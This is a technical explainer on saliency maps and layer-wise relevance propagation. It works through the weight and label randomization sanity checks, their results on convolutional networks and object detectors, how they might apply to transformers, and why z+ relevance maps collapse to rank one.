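# Sanity checks for saliency methods on transformers and layer-wise relevance propagation

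## Saliency maps, relevance propagation and the randomization test

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns one score per class. A language model takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns one score per possible next token. A saliency method gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to one of these scores. These numbers, one per pixel, patch or token, form an attribution map, and for images people usually display it as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use these maps to look for models that get the right answer for a bad reason. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that turned out to recognize horses by a copyright tag in the photographs.

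Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because nobody has a correct map to compare them against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an input with *d* features has *d* unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. For a while, researchers judged methods largely by whether the heatmaps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a quick check, which is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, destroying everything the network learned, and compute the map again. If the map looks the same, the original cannot have shown anything the network learned. It may have shown the edges in the picture or the network's architecture.

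Adebayo and colleagues ran the randomization test on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and on small fully connected networks. The test may mean something different for transformers and for a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), depending on how the methods and the test work.

### Maps from gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S(x)$ is the score of one class on input $x$. It measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. On a linear model $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, while gradient times input is $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$, the two terms that add up to the score.

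Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often an all-zero image, to the real input, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$E_{IG}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,dt$$

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass that computes the gradient by also setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot identify what counts against a class. Grad-CAM computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps to get one weight per map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse, so some people multiply it by a Guided Backpropagation map and call the product Guided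 Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad works on top of any of these methods by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of the input.

These methods can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. For example, the score $S = x_1x_2$ is 1 at the point $(1,1)$. Gradient times input gives $(1,1)$, which sums to 2. Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ but $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through this example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and call both Integrated Gradients results valid relative to their baselines. Products matter here because transformers contain many of them.

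### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) described layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output score and passes it backward one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The share of the score assigned to a neuron, pixel or token is its relevance. Relevance must sum to the same total at every layer, a constraint called conservation. The paper defines LRP by this constraint rather than by a formula, and many different rules satisfy it.

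The general form is that each neuron shares what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Let $x_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $z_{jk} = x_jw_{jk}$ the contribution of $j$ to $k$. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_l z_{lk}}\,R_k$$

where the inner sum runs over all inputs of $k$, including its bias term. (The bias takes a share too, and that relevance never reaches the pixels, so in practice conservation is approximate.) The formula misbehaves when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero and the shares blow up. The named rules are mostly different ways of handling this. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution:

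- The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator: $z_{jk}/(\varepsilon + \sum_l z_{lk})$. Some relevance disappears into $\varepsilon$.
- The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight: $(z_{jk} + \gamma z^+_{jk})/\sum_l (z_{lk} + \gamma z^+_{lk})$.
- The alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately: $\alpha\, z^+_{jk}/\sum_l z^+_{lk} - \beta\, z^-_{jk}/\sum_l z^-_{lk}$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The 2015 paper writes the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and lets $\beta$ be negative, which comes to the same thing.
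- The z+ rule is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. It counts only positive contributions, and the gamma rule approaches it as $\gamma$ grows.

A single neuron is enough to show how much these differ. Suppose its inputs are 3, 1 and 2, its weights are 1, 2 and −2, and it has relevance 1 to pass down. The contributions are 3, 2 and −4, and the neuron outputs their sum, 1.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
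|---|---|---|---|---|
| General formula, no stabilizer | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| z+ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Under the epsilon rule, each denominator is 1 + 0.25, so the shares are 3/1.25, 2/1.25 and −4/1.25, and a fifth of the relevance is lost. Under the z+ rule, the third input gets no relevance, even though it has the largest effect on this neuron, and the other two split the relevance 3 to 2.

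Gradient times input gives exactly the values in the first row of the table for this neuron. The epsilon rule and gradient times input also produce the same map for a whole network with ReLU units and no biases, as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. "LRP" therefore covers methods as different as gradient times input and the z+ rule, and published heatmaps often combine them. Samek and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers below. A conclusion about LRP means little unless we know which rule was used in each layer.

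*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) describes applying a propagation rule through a whole network as a chain of matrix multiplications, one matrix per layer. Each column of a matrix holds the shares of relevance that one upper neuron passes to its inputs, and for a conserving rule each column sums to 1. Under the z+ rule, every entry is also between 0 and 1. Randomizing the weights changes which entries are large, but it cannot make any entry negative or change the column sums, whereas an ordinary gradient has neither constraint.

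LRP also depends on how a network computes its output. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the function is $f = x_1$. A single neuron with weights 1 and 0 gives all the relevance to $x_1$ under any of the rules. Now compute the same function in two steps, as $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, with output $h_1 - h_2$. The z+ rule assigns all the relevance to $h_1$ and then splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The unstabilized formula still gives relevances of 1 and 0. The z+ rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function should receive the same map.

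### The two tests as procedures

The parameter randomization test compares a method's maps for a trained model with its maps for the same model after some or all weights become random. In its best-known form, cascading randomization, it runs like this:

1. Compute the attribution maps of the trained network for a set of inputs.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random draws. Adebayo and colleagues drew from a truncated normal distribution and report that a uniform one gave the same results.
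3. Compute the maps again for the same inputs and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, leaving the layers above it random, and repeat until the layer nearest the input is random too.

The test produces a curve of similarity against depth. In large networks, each step can randomize a block of layers instead of a single layer. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, from the top down in 17 steps, resetting the biases and normalization variables along with the filter weights. They also ran an independent version, which randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others trained, to see which layers a method depends on.

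The cascade randomizes layers from the output toward the input, so the layers near the input are still trained during the early steps. The network still extracts its learned textures and shapes from the image, but the layers that process them further have random weights. A map that changes little at this stage might be insensitive to the model's weights, or it might reflect the layers that are still trained. By the last step no trained layers remain, which rules out the second explanation.

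The label randomization test shuffles the labels of the training set rather than randomizing the network's weights. One trains a second network of the same architecture on the shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the network trained on true labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained until accuracy on the shuffled training set passed 95 percent, which a network can only reach by memorizing, since accuracy on new images stays at chance. If a method gives both networks the same maps, the maps cannot depend on the relation between images and labels. The test requires a second training run, which takes little compute on MNIST, the small data set of handwritten digits they used, but a great deal for a large language model.

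Both tests can rule out a saliency method, but they can't confirm that its maps are correct. A method whose maps ignore the weights is no use for debugging, because debugging is about the weights. But a change in the map is only weak evidence that the original map was right, since a program that returned fresh noise every time would easily pass both tests.

### Measuring similarity and faithfulness

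Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1 and then compared maps with four measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two rankings agree. They computed it on both the raw scores and their absolute values, which can give very different results. For example, if the shares 3, 2 and −4 from the neuron above all change sign, the correlation between the old and new shares is −1 on raw scores and +1 on absolute values.

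The other two measures come from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a 5-pixel-wide window over both maps and compares their local averages, their local contrast and how their values vary together. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) summarizes each 16-by-16-pixel cell of an image by the directions in which brightness changes, and the measure is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' summaries. Both measures respond to visible structure such as outlines. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise and got values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so zero can reasonably be taken to mean that two maps are unrelated.

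High correlations are harder to interpret. Gradient times input gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever the weights, and such pixels can make up most of an image of a handwritten digit. Two maps that share a blank background will therefore correlate to some extent in absolute value even if their scores on the digit are unrelated. The signs can still show the difference, since random weights scramble them. Signs don't help for a map computed from a positive score with the z+ rule throughout, because every value in the map is zero or above and the Spearman correlation is the same with or without absolute values.

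None of this measures faithfulness, the usual criterion for whether a map is right about the model it came from. Faithfulness is how well a map predicts the change in the model's output when parts of the input are removed. Pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, alters pixels from the highest score down and tracks how fast the class score falls. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when a single input feature is removed. For the neuron above, whose ReLU turns any negative sum into 0, the three leave-one-out scores are 1, 1 and −4. The z+ shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the third input gets no share even though removing it raises the output by 4. Removing pixels also produces images unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that one therefore cannot easily tell whether the score fell because the pixels mattered or because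 the altered image was unfamiliar to the model.

### What a transformer changes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are the pieces of text, and in a vision transformer they are square patches of the image. Each token enters as a vector, and a stack of identical blocks then updates the vectors. A block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes a query, a key and a value, compares queries with keys, and turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and sum to 1. Each token then receives the weighted sum of the values:

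$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $d$ the length of a key vector. Several such units, called heads, run side by side. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network that processes each token on its own. A residual connection around each part adds the part's input to its output, so that the block only has to compute a correction. LayerNorm, usually placed before each part, rescales a token's vector to mean zero and standard deviation one and then applies a learned scale and shift.

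Attention rollout is a saliency method based on attention weights. It averages the weights over heads, adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results through all the blocks to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final token representations. Because it never uses the class score, randomizing the network's output layer leaves the rollout map exactly the same.

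Several of these parts could affect a randomization test, the residual connection probably most of all. In a plain convolutional network, randomizing a layer scrambles everything that passes through it. In a transformer block, the residual path has no weights to randomize, so a copy of each token's vector bypasses the randomized weights. If those weights are small, the copy makes up most of the block's output. Relevance can take the same path backward. A map may therefore keep much of its pattern after several blocks are randomized, which does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the saliency method.

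Attention weights raise a related problem. When random queries and keys are small, their products are near zero, so the softmax produces nearly equal weights and every token receives roughly the average of all the values. The randomized layer then averages information across tokens instead of scrambling it, so the size of the random weights matters in designing the test.

LayerNorm partly undoes that choice because it rescales its input. It also makes LRP harder to apply. Samek and colleagues merge batch normalization, the usual kind in convolutional networks, into the neighbouring layer before propagating relevance. This works because batch normalization's mean and standard deviation are fixed after training. LayerNorm computes them afresh for every token, so it can't be merged in the same way.

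The LRP rules rest on assumptions that do not hold in transformers. Bach and colleagues derived theirs for neurons that apply a function to a sum of separate terms, one per input. Attention needs its own rules because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. The usual justification for the epsilon and gamma rules also assumes activations of zero or above, as a ReLU guarantees, but a transformer's vectors have entries of both signs. Negative activations also make the gamma rule ambiguous. Samek and colleagues give extra weight to positive *weights*, while Binder and colleagues give it to positive *contributions*, and the two versions agree only when activations are not negative.

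Transformers also change the shape of the maps. A vision transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 patches to score, while a sentence may be a sequence of twenty tokens. SSIM and HOG depend on two-dimensional image structure, so they don't apply to a sentence. Rank correlation still applies, but it is noisy with twenty items, and two unrelated maps will fairly often correlate at 0.3 or more, positively or negatively. In a language model, the bottom layer is a learned table that assigns each token its vector, and whoever runs the test has to decide whether the cascade should randomize that table too.

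## The 2018 tests on convolutional image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues compared eight kinds of attribution map: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad versions of the gradient and of Integrated Gradients. Their main network was an Inception v3 with published ImageNet weights, whose top five predictions included the right label for 93.9 percent of test images. They also trained two small networks, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected network, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST these reached 99.2 and 98.7 percent accuracy respectively, so both had learned a lot that randomization could remove.

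### Randomizing the weights

Inception v3 has an output layer, eleven blocks that each combine filters of several sizes, and five plain convolutional layers nearest the image. The cascade randomized these in 17 steps, starting with the output layer. The gradient map changed drastically at the first step and stayed noisy from then on. The Grad-CAM map changed too. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same at every step, on Inception and on the small networks, even when no trained weights remained.

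The paper also tests an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Adebayo and colleagues randomized all of its weights at once. The Guided Backpropagation maps before and after are practically indistinguishable, so a doctor could not tell from the second map that the network was untrained.

Randomizing one layer at a time split the methods in the same way. The saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, whether the randomized layer was close to the output or the image.

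The verdicts on Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM are weaker than they look. Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM curve for Inception is at the top of the plot, close to the curves for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so many of them look alike inside a 5-pixel window. An anonymous conference reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to its Guided Backpropagation maps. In one picture, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a score of zero, so the Guided Grad-CAM map, which is the product of the other two, should also have been zero there, but it wasn't. If the published maps have the same fault, the paper's results for Guided Grad-CAM are actually a second set of results for Guided Backpropagation.

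Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fit neither group. The bird was still visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of Inception were randomized, and the Spearman correlation on absolute values, SSIM and HOG all showed that the heatmaps still resembled the originals. However, the Spearman correlation on signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why the result depends on the similarity measure

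Both methods multiply the input by something that comes from the weights. Once the weights are random, that second factor is roughly a random vector $u$, and the map is $x \odot u$. Another random network would give $x \odot v$. The signs of $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, so the signed correlation between the two maps is about zero. Their sizes, however, share the factor $|x|$:

$$\log|x_iu_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|u_i|, \qquad \log|x_iv_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|v_i|$$

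If $V_x$ is the variance of $\log|x_i|$ across the pixels and $V_u$ is the variance of both $\log|u_i|$ and $\log|v_i|$, the correlation between $\log|x_i u_i|$ and $\log|x_i v_i|$ is $V_x/(V_x+V_u)$. When $V_x = V_u$, the correlation is one half, even though the two networks have nothing in common. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, so the Spearman correlation on absolute values will be similar.

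Adebayo and colleagues checked this without any network. They drew pairs of random vectors, multiplied both by the same ImageNet image and compared the products. The input dominated, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient is noisy, which it usually is. On a linear model one can see it directly: with random weights $w$, the gradient is $w$, which looks like white noise, while Integrated Gradients gives $(x-\bar{x}) \odot w$, a noisy copy of the picture. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of one half, which rescaling the maps removes.)

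Zero pixels make the effect much stronger. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop version of the work, had found a correlation close to 1 on absolute values for Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the people who had introduced Integrated Gradients, objected in their reply, *A Note About*, pointing out that nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of those pixels a score of exactly zero, as does gradient times input.

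How much correlation this creates is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated. The Spearman correlation on absolute values is then

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

which is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the same thing by simulation, with values above 0.8 once half of the pixels were zero in both maps. A correlation near 1 on MNIST was therefore certain before anyone randomized a weight. With signs kept, the zeros sit in the middle of both rankings and add nothing.

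They then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images, leaving out the black pixels. The correlation of absolute values dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, then levelled off around 0.4. When they multiplied digits by pairs of random vectors, the products correlated at 0.424 on average, so for this method and these images, a value of about 0.4 means that the two maps share nothing except the input. With signed scores and the black pixels left in, the correlation went to 0.0.

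The conference paper reports both signed and absolute correlations, and its results agree with the reply. But its calibration against pure noise does not address the problem, because pure noise contains no trace of the input. A method that multiplies by the input should be compared with noise multiplied by the same input.

Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, then, and the remaining complaint is about how its maps are displayed. People often view the maps in absolute value, which can make a map from a random network look like one from a trained network. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and they accept that visualization needs more work. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, and in Sundararajan and Taly's experiment this sum approached zero as randomization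 progressed. Scaling every map to the range from −1 to 1 hides this change. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this information is lost but contend that the loss does not affect how people perceive the maps.

### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label randomization test only on the small networks, for both MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient maps, with or without SmoothGrad, differed substantially between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which looks like a sensible explanation even though the network had memorized random labels. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, many signs flipped but the outline of the digit remained, as expected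 from multiplying by the input.

Similar maps are weaker evidence against a method in this test than in the parameter test. Another reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. A network trained on shuffled labels still has to tell one handwritten zero from another, which it can only do from their strokes. A faithful method could therefore produce similar maps for this network and one trained on the true labels. Random weights don't have this problem, because no training has shaped them. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps, which seems reasonable.

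### Edge detectors and architecture

Adebayo and colleagues begin their explanation of the failures by comparing the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a model or training data. They made the comparison on images of a bird, some corn and a terrier. Guided Backpropagation and its variants came closest to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM. They also multiplied an image by its own edge map, which blanks out everything except the edges, and computed saliency maps for the result. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these looked much like the maps for the original image. They worry about confirmation bias, because someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily take it as the reason for the label.

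They then analyzed a very small network. It slides a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results to get the score $S$. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a ReLU unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The image affects the gradient only through this pattern of on and off. In an even region all the units do the same thing, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

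An untrained network can produce a clean edge map from a single row of pixels. Suppose the brightness is 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, continuing evenly on both sides, and a random filter has weights 1, −2 and 0.5 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. Each unit computes −0.5 in the dark region, −3.5 at the first bright pixel and −1.5 in the rest of the bright region, so these units are off. Only the unit at the last dark pixel is on, with 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. The gradient is therefore 1, −2 and 0.5 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else.

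The map in this example is right, however, because those three pixels are the only ones where a small change affects the score. The reviewer who questioned the label test also objected that a convolutional layer followed by pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a correct explanation of it should show edges. The plain gradient shows edges here and passed the tests, so resemblance to an edge detector can't be the fault by itself. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that it produces the same map for a trained Inception as for a random one, although the two networks compute very different things. Extending the example from one layer to a deep network is also a guess, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies".

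They also offer a more general explanation, that the architecture acts as a prior. A convolutional network with random weights already treats images in a particular way. Other researchers had removed noise from a picture, sharpened it or filled in missing parts by fitting such a network to that picture alone. A map that ignores the weights could therefore still contain information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept such maps for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes debugging a trained model. The workshop version had conjectured more specifically that the features of the lowest layers dominate the maps, and that the architecture largely determines those features even without training. If that is right, whether a method passes the tests could depend on the architecture.

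### What the paper claimed, and the LRP rule it tested

Adebayo and colleagues claim that methods that fail the tests cannot support any task that needs an explanation faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. They do not claim that methods that pass can support such tasks. They treat passing as a necessary condition to check before using a method, and describe the paper as a step toward better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later critics disputed that passing is even necessary. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the image tasks used in 2018 confound the test, and Binder (2022) argued that uninformative noise does well on it.

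The paper tests only one variant of LRP, the epsilon rule, in an appendix experiment on MNIST that also includes DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input. On networks with ReLU units, the epsilon rule is nearly the same as gradient times input, so its results under cascading randomization mostly repeat those the paper already had for that method, including the dependence on signs and black pixels. The paper does not test the z+ rule, which other researchers later showed reacts weakly to randomized upper layers. It also omits the gamma rule, the other alpha-beta rules and the mixtures of rules that people use for published heatmaps.

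### The same tests on object detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) was an early check of whether the verdicts carry over to other networks. An object detector labels each object in a picture and draws a box around it, so a saliency method can explain either the class score or one of the four box coordinates. The paper used three detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. The saliency methods were Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each.

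The researchers randomized increasing shares of the weights, starting from the output, and measured SSIM on 15 images. They also judged the maps of the fully randomized detectors by eye against six criteria, such as whether the map looked like an edge map, whether its texture had changed and whether it showed artifacts. Each criterion was worth plus or minus one point, with a bonus point for meeting at least one, so the best possible score was 7. The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as their base methods.

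| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The results on these scores vary by model. With random weights, Faster R-CNN produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because one checkerboard resembles another. SSD512 with random weights produced maps that looked like edge maps but also highlighted things other than the object in question.

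The paper's overall verdicts are unclear because its discussion and conclusion contradict each other. In the discussion, Padmanabhan and colleagues write that every method passes the parameter test, since the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. In the conclusion, they write that Faster R-CNN fails, SSD is insensitive to randomized weights, and only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the parameter and label tests. But they ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed it. They also left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, so the experiment can't show whether the methods that passed in 2018 still pass on detectors. Without a signed rank correlation, it also can't distinguish a change of sign from a change of outline in Integrated Gradients.

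Padmanabhan and colleagues explain the result for Guided Backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method that scored 7 was the plain gradient. Most vision transformers also use a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. Standard Guided Backpropagation therefore reduces to the gradient on them too, and its failure in 2018 doesn't apply to them.

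## Why some relevance rules ignore the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues tested only the epsilon rule, which behaves almost like gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) applied cascading randomization to the z+ rule and other versions of LRP, and found that the maps hardly change when the later layers are randomized. The paper attributes this to the way the z+ rule multiplies one non-negative matrix per layer, since a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector into the same pattern. This is called rank-one collapse because the product approaches a matrix of rank one. After the collapse, the last layer can change only the overall size and sign of the map, even though it decides which class the network predicts.

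### An example with two neurons

Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons, and the z+ rule happens to give the same shares at each layer:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first column, the first upper neuron passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30 percent to the second. Both columns sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. Suppose the two upper neurons are the scores for "cat" and "dog", each equal to 1. We start from (1, 0) to explain the cat score and from (0, 1) to explain the dog score.

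| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

The two starting vectors differ by (1, −1), and multiplying this difference by $M$ gives (0.3, −0.3). So (1, −1) is an eigenvector of $M$, a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue, the scaling factor, is 0.3. After five layers, each entry of the difference has magnitude $0.3^5$, about 0.002. The other eigenvalue is 1, with eigenvector (4/7, 3/7), and both maps approach this vector.

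The columns of $M^5$ are therefore nearly identical. In a matrix of rank one, every column is a multiple of a single vector $c$, so the matrix has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, a multiple of $c$, so the map has the pattern $c$ regardless of what the later layers put into $v$.

Randomizing an upper layer doesn't change the activations below it, because a network computes its activations from the image upward. The matrices of shares for the lower layers therefore stay the same too. In the same example, suppose randomization replaces one of the five matrices with a matrix whose columns are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The map for "cat" is originally (0.572, 0.428). It becomes (0.568, 0.432) if we replace the matrix nearest the output, and (0.328, 0.672) if we replace the one nearest the input. The map still depends on the image and the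 lower weights, so under collapse the similarity curve should stay high for most of the cascade and fall near the end.

### The theorem and its conditions

In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product $A_1A_2A_3\cdots$ of non-negative matrices still converges to a matrix of rank one, provided that:

- the matrices have no columns of zeros and do not grow in size without limit;
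- the sequence of matrices approaches a limit;
- the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns.

Other mathematicians had already proved similar results for square matrices. Geometrically, the columns of $A_1$ span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of those columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone, and the columns of the next product lie inside a narrower one. Sixt and colleagues track the largest angle between any two columns, which can never grow, and show that it must shrink to zero unless the limit is one of the excluded cases.

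Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no input in common, since otherwise their dot product would be positive. If the columns sum to 1 and two relevance vectors have the same total, one layer multiplies the summed absolute difference between the vectors by at most half the largest summed absolute difference between two columns. In the example, the columns differ by 0.3 in each entry, which gives 0.6 in total and a factor of 0.3. If two columns share no input, the factor is 1 and the difference need not shrink.

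The theorem is about a product of infinitely many matrices, but a network has only, say, 16 or 50 layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 16 layers of weights. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even with half of the matrices' entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

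Fully connected layers under the z+ rule meet the conditions for this collapse, but convolutions only partly do. A 1-by-1 convolution treats each position in the image separately, so neurons at different positions share no inputs and their columns are orthogonal. The collapse then happens within each position, where the mixture of features becomes fixed but the amount of relevance can still vary. In a 3-by-3 convolution, neurons at neighbouring positions share inputs, so the collapse spreads slowly across the image. It spreads much faster in the last block of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with residual connections, because the feature maps there are only 7 by 7 and a few 3-by-3 filters cover the whole image.

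### What happened on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images and three kinds of measurement.

The first test for collapse keeps the weights fixed and changes the class being explained from the true class to a random one, so only the starting vector differs. The methods that collapse gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" look the same, and the paper reports an L1 norm of 0.000371 for their difference.

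The second measurement, cascading randomization, split the methods into the same two groups on both large networks. The maps from one group stayed at an SSIM close to 1 even after randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Random weights can turn the explained score negative, which flips the sign of a z+ map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher SSIM. This is reasonable for comparing patterns, but a measure that takes sign into account would show a large change for some of these images.

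The third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, does not analyze the weights directly. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagated both backward, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each earlier layer. In a fully collapsed chain, the results point in the same direction, up to sign. They drew five random vectors for each image. In convolutional layers they computed the cosine at each position separately, so a value near 1 means that the mixture of features at a position no longer depends on the later layers, though the map as a whole can still vary.

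All but two methods reached a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its cosine similarity came within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network, so this convergence evidently does not require a deep network.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| z+ rule, also used by Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation | collapses, as the theorem predicts |
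| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | collapses in the measurements |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | collapses considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternAttribution | collapses more slowly, still exponentially |
| Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, RectGrad | ignore later layers, for a different reason |
| Unstabilized LRP formula | does not collapse |
| DeepLIFT | does not collapse |

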